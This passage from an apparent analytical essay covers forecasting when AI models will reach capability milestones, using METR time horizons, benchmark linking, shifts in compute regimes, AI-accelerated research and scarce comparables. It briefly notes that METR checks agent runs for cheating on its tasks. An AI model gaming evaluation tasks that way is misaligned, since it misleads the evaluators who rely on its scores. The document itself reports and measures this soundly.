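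A single number also hides specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. If the milestone is a long software project, a forecaster who looked only at overall capability would underestimate a developer that favours software. A scale fitted only to software benchmarks would suit the milestone better, but it would have fewer scores and fewer overlaps to link the benchmarks.

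*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that converting models' scores on the Epoch index into time horizons at 80% success gave figures 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reported for its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The two kinds of horizon measure different things, so the conversion isn't necessarily wrong. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can check the answers, while work inside a company is messier. But a factor of 33 is five doublings, or more than two years of progress at 2.2 doublings a year. A forecaster therefore has to specify which kind of work a 160-hour milestone refers to before using either scale to predict when it will be reached.

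### METR's time horizon

To address this problem, METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, instead of inferring it from models' scores. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to unusually slow attempts than an ordinary average does. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses expert estimates or times from its quality checks.

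Each AI agent then attempts every task six times, up to a limit on tokens and time. METR checks the runs for cheating and for budgets that were too small, and fits a curve to the results. In symbols, with *t* for the length of the task and *h* for the model's time horizon:

chance of success = σ(*β* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

This has the same form as Epoch AI's equation, with log₂ *h* as the capability and log₂ *t* as the difficulty. A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task as long as its horizon, and *β* sets how quickly that chance falls on longer tasks. If a model has a 4-hour horizon and *β* is 0.6, it should succeed on 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks.

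The 50% success rate is an average, and a model's success rate can differ greatly from task to task. GPT-5's horizon on version 1.0 was a little over two hours. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the task. Someone who already knew the codebase might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

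Using only successful human attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have taken longest are more likely to give up. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. At 2.2 doublings a year, that brings a fixed milestone two to three months closer. It would be more worrying if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. Their times would then understate the length of the hardest tasks most, which would compress the top of the scale and distort the growth in horizons as well as the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler could not test this without further data from METR.

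### From version 1.0 to version 1.1

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon with 170 tasks. For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, for a total of 228. It fixed or removed tasks with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the uncertainty ranges for strong models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

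METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, and the oldest would have needed major changes to the agent software. METR also left out models that were far from the frontier when they came out, because they were unlikely to affect the trend. That is reasonable for a trend line but costly for a comparables forecaster, who also wants to know how the weaker model lines progressed. METR's January announcement lists seven models with figures on both versions:

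| Model | Horizon on 1.0 (minutes) | Horizon on 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Progress looks faster on version 1.1 because its estimates are lower for the old models and higher for the new ones. The doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, compared with 165 on version 1.0. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, so the two versions measure slightly different things. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is weak evidence of stability because METR had to reuse the old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

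Version 1.1 soon had too few hard tasks. On 8 May 2026, METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A 160-hour milestone is more than three doublings beyond that limit, so version 1.1 could not have shown convincingly that a model had reached it.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, extends the measurements with tasks that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes as much longer and more open-ended. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a week is 40 hours and that pace holds, the length would reach 160 hours in about seven months, in mid-2027. METR's original extrapolation,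 made in 2025, put a 167-hour horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Progress has clearly been faster than that trend, but it is hard to tell by how much because the tasks have changed.

The new tasks also test different abilities. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Older models' gains on software tasks with checkable answers may be a poor guide to how quickly their successors will improve at this kind of work, even if a forecaster converts the scores carefully.

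### Linking old scores to new ones

*Benchmark linking* converts scores on one test or version to the scale of another, using models that took both. Costa tested two such links in an audit of the public record up to 12 August 2026. Costa originally set out to forecast AI milestones but found that the data could not support the forecast without strong extra assumptions. The audit covers a selected sample of 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events, including releases, results, corrections and findings of contamination. Of its 71 substantive measurements, 52 come from METR's version 1.1, so an error in METR's method would affect most of the record.

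Costa fitted each link with a straight line:

*g*(new score) = *a* + *b* × *g*(old score) + error

Here *g* is the chosen way of expressing a score, such as its logarithm. Gains depend only on the slope *b*, because subtracting one converted score from another cancels the constant *a*. If *b* is 1, the new version shifts every score by the same amount and leaves gains unchanged. Any other slope stretches or shrinks them.

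For the seven models with horizons from both METR versions, the slope of log₂ horizon on version 1.1 against version 1.0 is 1.206, with a 95% range of 1.021 to 1.390. One doubling on version 1.0 therefore corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on version 1.1. Leaving out any one model gives a slope between 1.126 and 1.275, so the result doesn't depend on a single model.

The estimate may be too low. Costa's method treats the old horizons as exact, and random error in them flattens the fitted line. The two versions also share 155 tasks, some of them revised. A model that happens to be good at those tasks will do well on both versions, which pulls the slope towards 1.

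Costa's other link is between MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and MMLU-Pro, a harder test with different questions and more answer options. Six models have scores on both. The slope from MMLU to MMLU-Pro is 0.976 in log-odds, 1.043 on the similar probit scale, 1.312 in plain percentages and 1.984 in logarithms. Lines fitted on these four scales can all describe the six models reasonably well and still give very different forecasts.

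Suppose a past model line rose from 80% to 90% on MMLU, and a new model scores 85% on MMLU-Pro. Converting the gain in log-odds gives a predicted score of 93% for the new model's successor. Plain percentages give 98%. Logarithms give 107%, which is impossible, so they can't be used near the top of the test. The six models don't provide enough evidence to choose between log-odds and plain percentages. Costa also cautions that MMLU-Pro changes the reasoning that questions require, so a close statistical fit would not show that both tests measure the same ability.

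Both links are based on so few models that a study has an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differs from 1 by about 25%, but would usually miss a smaller difference. The log-odds slope of 0.976 is therefore poor evidence that gains carry over unchanged from MMLU to MMLU-Pro. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 23 shared models for MMLU and 31 for METR, assuming similar noise and a similar spread of scores. Fewer might be enough if the shared models were chosen to cover the whole range of scores.

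### How the link changes a forecast

The slope has a large effect on the earlier example, in which five comparables gained between 1.5 and 3.6 doublings in a year and the new model needed three to go from 4 hours to 32. Suppose METR measured the comparables on version 1.0, while the new model's horizon and the milestone are on version 1.1. The forecaster then multiplies each comparable's gain by the slope before checking whether it reaches three doublings.

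| Comparable | Weight | Gain on 1.0 | Converted, slope 1.021 | Converted, slope 1.206 | Converted, slope 1.390 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1.5 | 1.53 | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| B | 0.25 | 1.9 | 1.94 | 2.29 | 2.64 |
| C | 0.20 | 2.4 | 2.45 | 2.89 | 3.34 |
| D | 0.15 | 2.8 | 2.86 | 3.38 | 3.89 |
| E | 0.10 | 3.6 | 3.68 | 4.34 | 5.00 |
| Probability within 12 months | | | 10% | 25% | 45% |

At Costa's central estimate, D passes the threshold in addition to E, which raises the probability from 10% to 25%. Across the 95% range of slopes, the probability runs from 10% to 45%. At constant rates, the median arrival moves from about 19 months to 16.

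Some of this sensitivity comes from having only five comparables, each of which either passes or fails. Spreading each gain into the same bell curve as before removes the jumps, but the probability still rises from 17% to 32%, with a range of 18% to 46%. PECOTA's wild forecast for Matt Wieters came from a bad conversion of this kind, from the minor leagues to the majors.

One slope may also not apply at every level. METR's January figures give a slope of 1.26 for all seven shared models, a little above Costa's, possibly because METR corrected its results in March. But for the five models released in 2025, which had old horizons of about one to five hours, the slope is only 1.03. Nearly all of the stretching comes from the two versions of GPT-4, which had horizons under ten minutes. The 95% range for the five newer models runs from about 0.6 to 1.5, so a slope of 1.2 is still possible. Still,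 a forecaster whose comparison models all had horizons of an hour or more would have little basis for raising the probability from 10% to 25%.

The best remedy is to run the older comparison models on the new tasks, which avoids the conversion. METR's November tasks make this necessary again, and more urgent, because they extend into a range where version 1.1 was already unreliable. Testing a few dozen older models on them, including some that were never at the frontier, would give forecasters a usable link between old and new results, but it has to be done while those models are still available.

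## When the way compute is used changes

Even if METR ran every old model on its newest tasks, past gains would be a fair guide to future ones only while developers kept making progress in much the same way. A *compute regime* is a period in which developers turn computing power into capability by broadly one method. When the method changes, an old model can match a new one on every feature in the distance formula, yet the gains that followed it can be very different from those that will follow the new one. The closest equivalent in baseball is the league-wide fall in hitting in 2010, which every projection system missed because all their data came from before it.

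### From larger models to longer reasoning

For several years, the most reliable way to build a better language model was to do a larger *pretraining* run. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss at the end measures how well it has learned. During those years, it made sense to match models on training compute, and a model's successor was usually bigger.

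That pattern no longer held by December 2024, when Google announced Gemini 2.0. Anthropic had still not released Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model in its family, and Understanding AI noted that the company no longer promised it for "later this year" on its website. Google hadn't released a new large model since Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a year earlier. One likely reason was that smaller models had turned out better than expected. A forecaster tracking each developer's largest model would have had no successor to measure.

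Around the same time, developers began to put much more effort into *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training that has a model practise tasks and strengthens whatever worked. They also let models reason for longer before answering. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. A Japanese summary of the article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists figures for four OpenAI models. AECI is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

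| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has much the lowest loss, yet o3, which OpenAI released two months later, scores 12 points higher. Judged on pretraining alone, o3 was a step backwards. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140, so their gains must have come mostly from later training. (Each company measures loss with its own code, so a forecaster can't compare OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's.)

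Older models without reasoning make forecasts for a reasoning model too low, because their successors mostly improved more slowly. The last few models before the change make them too high, because their successors' gains include a leap that a model that already reasons can't repeat. From GPT-4o to o1, the score rose by 15.5 points with no change in loss. That is more than a year's progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for reasoning models, if a point is worth about the same on both indexes.

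Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the break was real. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, using only results up to a cut-off date, and scored each curve on later results, mainly those from the next six months. They repeated the test after moving the cut-off forward by one result. On Epoch AI's index, METR's time horizon and an index of maths benchmarks, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

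The fourth measure came from WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single line through all the models did best on this measure. Developers may not have aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks with these limits. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a break reliably.

Separating the two kinds of model therefore helped on three measures but not on the fourth. It is also hard to decide which feature should distinguish them, because developers increased reinforcement learning, compute per answer and written-out reasoning within the same few months. "Reasoning model" is a rough label for all three changes.

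### Efficiency and effective compute

Training compute also becomes a worse guide over time within a single regime. *Algorithmic efficiency* is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given number of operations. A method that gives the same result with half the operations is a *compute multiplier* of 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes *effective compute* as the product of the two inputs:

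effective compute = compute multipliers × training compute

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a run that uses 10²⁵ operations today matches one that used 3.6 × 10²⁶ (10²⁵ × 6²) two years ago.

Matching on raw compute can therefore pick the wrong comparison model. Suppose a developer trains a new model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the records contain a two-year-old model trained with the same amount and a one-year-old model trained with 2 × 10²⁶. In today's terms, the two-year-old model's training was equivalent to only 5 × 10²⁵ ÷ 36, or 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 36 times less than the new model's. The one-year-old model is a closer match, because its training was equivalent to 2 × 10²⁶ ÷ 6, or 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is within a factor of 1.5 of the new model's.

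The correction depends heavily on how fast efficiency improved. If it improved threefold a year, the 10²⁵-operation run would match a run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations from two years ago. If it improved tenfold a year, the same run would match one of 10²⁷ operations, about 11 times as many.

Even perfect data might not give a single rate, because some methods work much better in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only part of the network at a time. In this example, the design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A researcher who measured it only in the smaller run would understate its value to a frontier developer by a factor of about 3.6.

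The rate at which multipliers grow can also change when compute is used differently. If capabilities advance twice as fast while training compute grows as before, multipliers have to supply all the extra progress. Cotra estimates that they would need to grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast. A sixfold yearly gain would then become a gain of 6^2.5 to 6³, or roughly 90- to 220-fold a year. This estimate rests on too many assumptions to count as a measurement, but a fixed sixfold correction could clearly become badly outdated.

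For closed models, forecasters have also had to rely on outsiders' estimates of the raw compute. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply there points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

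Anthropic had led people to expect larger training runs. The AI writer Ethan Mollick, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, said Anthropic told him in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model but that future models would be much bigger. An outsider who then overestimated a model's compute by a factor of five would have been off by almost 11 months of efficiency gains at the sixfold rate.

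Correcting for efficiency helps less than it first appears to. As with overall strength, the closest matches to today's leaders are mostly too new to have a full year of successors. Comparing each model's compute with its rivals' at the time avoids this problem, but the correction then cancels out, because an efficiency multiplier that every developer shares raises the figures for the model and its rivals equally. Only differences in efficiency between developers remain, and those are mostly secret. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, though it can't see their data.

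### AI systems in the research

McCandlish also expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the algorithms research, even if training runs don't grow much. That would be a third regime. The main evidence that it has begun is METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic has doubled, which covers well-specified tasks.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR reached this estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

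The published part of the case relies on AECI. Scores since October 2025 have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

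The rest of the case is mostly secret. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers go faster. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but couldn't describe them publicly. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement that the hidden evidence supports a figure near 2. The wide range around that figure, from about 1.3 to 3, suggests that the evidence left it uncertain.

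METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and Lorica (2026) also stresses this in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But developers also use compute for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as depending on research labour to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45. If AI quadrupled the labour alone, progress would be about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55). Anthropic would have good reason to expand its research compute as well, and counting that growth reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

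The cause affects whether the new pace will last. A company can't keep increasing its research compute faster and faster for long. Gains from AI assistance could compound, but Cotra notes that new multipliers also get harder to find. AI would therefore have to help more and more just to keep the pace constant.

The recent acceleration may also be a delayed effect of the shift to reasoning models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that now includes a response to METR's report, nostalgebraist (2024) looks at each developer separately. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's didn't change until late 2025, when it doubled too. Because the doublings happened at different developers, they did not make the frontier four times as fast. If reinforcement learning caused both, OpenAI's models from late 2024 onwards are excellent comparables for Anthropic's newest ones,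 and OpenAI's pace stayed roughly constant after it doubled. If AI assistance caused the second, no past model line has been through anything similar.

Combined revenue growth can accelerate even when no single company's growth does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold rate in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total growth accelerated as Anthropic's share rose. This is another reason to compare model lines instead of periods in the frontier's history.

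A second rival explanation is that Anthropic's larger Mythos models produced a one-off jump. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit this explanation, but argues that the internal models rule it out and that including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart for different groups of models and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well, which would mean that part of the past year's gain won't recur.

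### From 10% to certainty

In the earlier example, five comparables gained 1.5, 1.9, 2.4, 2.8 and 3.6 doublings in a year, and the new model needed three. If all five predate the change, a forecaster might multiply their gains by the estimated speed-up. The table shows the result for several of METR's figures, first by counting comparables and then by spreading each gain into the same bell curve as before.

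| Speed-up | Where the figure comes from | Probability within 12 months | With bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | No change | 10% | 17% |
| 1.1 | Lowest of METR's analyses | 25% | 24% |
| 1.4 | All developers | 45% | 47% |
| 1.9 | Main estimate from AECI | 70% | 79% |
| 2.0 | METR's overall judgement | 100% | 84% |
| 2.8 | Top of the 95% range | 100% | Over 99% |

The original 10% comes entirely from comparable E. The 100% also depends on a single comparable, A, which has 30% of the weight and reaches exactly 3.0 when its gain doubles. At a speed-up of 1.99, A would fall just short and the probability would be 70%. With these five weights, the method can produce only six probabilities as the speed-up changes: 0%, 10%, 25%, 45%, 70% and 100%. Neither 10% nor 100% is much of a guide to how confident a forecaster should be.

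Bell curves remove the sudden steps, but the answer still ranges from 24% to over 99% across METR's figures. The appropriate speed-up also depends on who made the new model. A speed-up of 1.9 may suit Anthropic, but 1.4 seems a safer starting point for a developer with no known acceleration of its own.

Some comparables will have spent part of their year in each period. If *s* is the speed-up and *f* is the share of the year that fell after the change, the forecaster should multiply the gain by:

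*s* / (1 − *f* + *f* × *s*)

If the change doubles the pace of progress, the gain of a model whose year was split evenly between the old and new periods needs to be multiplied by 1.33. A model whose whole year came after the change needs no multiplier, because doubling its gain would count the speed-up twice.

### Testing the repairs

Instead of choosing a speed-up, a forecaster could estimate the pace from the gains of newer comparable models. An invented test shows how well this works. Suppose developers release models at a steady rate, and scores in each model line rose by 6 points a year until something changed a year ago. In one version, the pace rose to 14 points a year and stayed there. In the other, every line jumped by 5 points once and then went back to gaining 6 a year. The table shows each method's forecast for the coming year.

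| Method | Pace rose to 14 | One-off jump of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All comparables released 1 to 3 years ago | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| The same, with weights that halve for each year of age | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| Only comparables released 12 to 18 months ago | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Comparables released 6 to 12 months ago, with their six-month gains doubled | 14.0 | 6.0 |
| Actual gain | 14.0 | 6.0 |

A year after the change, an estimate from the full set of comparables reflects only a quarter of the rise in pace, because most of the records come wholly or partly from the old period. Giving recent records more weight barely helps. Using only the newest full-year records works much better when the pace has really changed, but after a one-off jump it gives nearly twice the true figure, because all of those records include the jump.

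Six-month records are right in both cases, but only because this test has no random error. If a measured gain has an error of 4.2 points, as in the earlier example, doubling a six-month gain raises the error for a single line to about 8.5 points, more than the 8-point difference between the old and new pace. Averaging nine independent lines would reduce the error to less than 3 points, if the forecaster could find nine in the same regime. As of December 2026, the only records at the new pace came from one developer, Anthropic, and nearly all the full-year comparables dated from the last weeks of 2025.

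None of these methods can forecast a larger gain than that of the fastest comparable. In the five-comparable example, the fastest gained 3.6 doublings a year, so no change of weights could produce the 4.4 that comes from doubling the average. Correcting compute for efficiency has the same limit because it changes which comparables the forecaster uses, but not their gains.

Unreleased models could shorten the wait by giving early signs of what a successor might gain. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts include three internal Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. A forecaster should keep internal models' dates separate from release dates, though, because an internal model appears on the chart before the public can use it, and mixing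 the two would make progress look faster than it was.

### Mixing the old pace and the new

A forecaster who can't tell which pace will hold can make a forecast for each and average them. If *p* is the probability that the new pace continues, then:

P(milestone) = *p* × P(milestone at the new pace) + (1 − *p*) × P(milestone at the old pace)

The bell curves give an 84% chance of reaching the milestone within 12 months at the new pace and a 17% chance at the old pace. With even odds that the new pace continues, the combined chance is 50%. It is 64% if the new pace has a 70% chance of continuing, and 37% if it has a 30% chance. With even odds and no bell curves, the median arrival is 12 months away, and the possible dates run from month 5 to month 24. The old pace alone would exclude anything before month 10, and the new pace alone would exclude anything after month 12.

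The case for a low *p* is that long trends have survived big changes in method. METR's estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days when it revised its tasks, and that period included both much larger models and the first reasoning models. Anthropic's trend did not bend in 2024, when OpenAI's did, and a single line fitted WeirdML V2 best. Cotra's account of research gives a reason to expect this, because companies add researchers and compute as discoveries get harder, and the two effects can roughly offset each other for years.

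Recent progress has been faster than the smooth trend since 2019 suggests, and forecasters who extended the long-run trend have tended to expect milestones too late. Before METR published its assessment, Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, using data from several developers. Mowshowitz also reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The evidence of acceleration is strongest for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A software milestone such as the 160-hour project is largely in that area, so it seems reasonable to give the new pace more than half the weight. For a milestone in work that is hard to check, the old pace deserves more weight.

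Forecasters can then update *p* as new results arrive. In the five-comparable example, the average gain over six months would be 1.1 doublings at the old pace and 2.2 at the new one. Suppose the new model's successors gain 2 doublings in six months, and results vary around the average with a standard deviation of half a doubling. That outcome is 4.7 times as likely at the new pace as at the old one, which raises *p* from 50% to 82%. A gain of 1 doubling in the first three months would have raised *p* only to 60%.

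Either pace could change. If developers' methods changed the pace twice between 2023 and 2026, and such changes happen at random, there is about a 39% chance of another within a year. Two events are far too few for a reliable rate, and if nostalgebraist is right, each developer has had only one. Still, a mixture of the two forecasts needs to give some weight to a pace outside both. Cotra warns that AI assistance could compound quickly, so part of that weight should go to a pace faster than any on record.

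METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how hard it is to notice such a change even from inside a company. METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July 2026 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's research is done by AI and how the company divides its compute. If other developers did the same, forecasters could look for a shift in how companies work, months before enough successor models had come out for it to show in the scores.

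## When there are too few comparables

The public record has few usable comparables, and correcting a flawed comparison usually leaves even fewer. Keeping only models tested on the newest tasks removes most of the older ones, and keeping only models from the current compute regime removes nearly every model with a full year of successors.

### What the public record holds

Only 7 of the 62 systems in Costa's audit have both a compute estimate and a time horizon. Compute estimates exist for all 35 open-weight models but only 8 of the 27 closed ones. All seven systems are closed models, and they all date from before 2026 because none of the newer closed models in the sample has a compute estimate.

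METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results, and only six come from peer-reviewed publications. A wider search would find more models, but probably not many more closed ones with public compute figures.

There are also few model generations to compare. Based on the whole numbers in the model names, OpenAI has reached its sixth GPT generation and Anthropic its fifth Claude generation, and Google had reached its third Gemini generation by April 2026. That gives about a dozen transitions between generations across the three companies.

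Counting smaller steps gives more cases, but the cases overlap. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) discusses the same series, which runs from 2022 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model. Four years contain only four separate 12-month periods, so the yearly gains of 13 models must cover many of the same months. For two models released three months apart, the yearly gains share nine months.

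The series also breaks in February 2026, which splits even this small set. Cotra and Denain's fitted line falls by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it.

### Which models are missing

Developers decide what to disclose, and they have reasons to hide the figures that matter most. The gaps are therefore not random, and dropping the incomplete cases can bias a forecast as well as make it less precise. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), admits that publishing the company's model losses "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions from METR's assessment. As a result, compute figures are scarcest for the leading models, which forecasters most want to match.

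Filling the gaps with an average would make this worse, because 35 of the 43 known values come from open-weight models. The average would mostly describe those models, but the forecaster would be applying it to closed models at the frontier. Costa objects that treating the missing figures as random makes a statistical assumption about which figures developers disclose.

A developer may also choose not to release a model whose training run disappoints, so the record of releases contains too few small gains. A forecaster who measures the gain from each release to the next will therefore be too optimistic. Comparing the developer's best released score on two dates a year apart avoids much of this bias, because the time spent on a failed run then counts as a period with no improvement.

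The available comparables also depend on which models are tested. METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models for which it had not estimated a time horizon. An evaluation takes at least a week or two, and METR tends to prioritize models whose results will help assess risks from AI autonomy.

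The losses from version 1.0 to version 1.1 were uneven. Version 1.0 covered 17 models that had set a new record and 16 that had not. At its launch, version 1.1 covered 11 record-setters and 3 others, by METR's count. These losses may explain why Costa found no open-weight model with a time horizon. Costa used only the figures from version 1.1, although METR had measured several open-weight models in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

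Leaving out models that fell behind makes typical progress look too fast. Suppose three model lines gain 1, 2 and 3 doublings in a year. The average is 2, but it rises to 2.5 if nobody retests the slowest line.

At the top of the range, the bias goes the other way. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. If a forecaster drops such models because they have no figure, the three lines average only 1.5 doublings. It is better to record the gain as "at least" the amount the tests can confirm. If that minimum covers the gap to the milestone, the comparable counts as a success.

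### How features use up the set

Each added feature makes a match harder to find. Suppose that a past model counts as similar only if it is within a tenth of the full range, in either direction, of the new one. If the past models are evenly spread along the range, about a fifth of them qualify. Requiring the same closeness on a second, unrelated feature keeps a fifth of those. With *d* features and *L* past cases:

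expected matches = *L* × 0.2^*d*

| Features matched | Of 7 models | Of 62 models | Of 20,000 player seasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 12 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 800 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 160 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 6 |

Even among PECOTA's 20,000 batter seasons, matching on five features leaves only about six comparable seasons, and the program matched players on more than five. It had to loosen its criteria for unusual players such as Suzuki.

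Real features are correlated, which makes matches easier to find. If models with more compute also tend to have higher scores, then models that match on compute are more likely to match on scores too. But a leading model is at the edge of the range, with past models only on one side of it, which halves the expected number of matches on strength from 12 to 6.

Weather forecasters have also had too few comparables. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz searched five years of twice-daily records for pairs of similar weather patterns, comparing the heights of three pressure levels at about 1,000 points across the Northern Hemisphere. *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances* (Platzer, Yiou and colleagues, 2021) recounts that Lorenz reported "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones".

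Another meteorologist, Huug van den Dool, explained why in 1994. The library needed to find a good match grows exponentially with the number of independent ways the weather can vary. Finding two patterns that agreed over the whole hemisphere, to within the errors of the instruments, would take about 10³⁰ years of records, while the universe is little more than 10¹⁰ years old.

Weather forecasters got around this shortage by matching conditions over a smaller area. To predict the weather at one place 12 hours ahead, they needed a past day that matched only within about 900 kilometres of it, and 30 years of records usually contained several good matches. Similarly, when the milestone is a software project, an AI forecaster can match models on software skills alone.

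Platzer and colleagues give a formula for how close the matches will be. The typical distance to the *k*-th best match among *L* cases is about:

distance = (*k*/*L*)^(1/*d*)

A distance of 1 is roughly the full spread of the cases. With 62 models, the fifth-best match is 0.08 away when matching on one feature, 0.28 on two and 0.43 on three. With 20,000 baseball player seasons, it is 0.19 away when matching on five. An AI forecaster who matches on two features therefore gets worse matches than a baseball forecaster who matches on five. Halving the distance on three features would take eight times as many models, or about 500.

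### A close match or a large set

The forecaster also has to decide how many matches to use. Averaging more of them reduces the effect of chance, but the extra ones are less similar. If the errors from chance are independent, the total error is roughly:

total error = √(chance error² / number of comparables + mismatch error²)

Suppose one line's measured gain has a chance error of 4.2 points. If using only the nearest line adds a mismatch error of 0.5 points, the total error is still about 4.2. Using three lines might raise the mismatch error to 1 point but lower the total to 2.6. With ten lines and a mismatch error of 3 points, the total rises to 3.3. Using three lines is the best of these options, but a forecaster would have to estimate the mismatch errors in advance from past cases.

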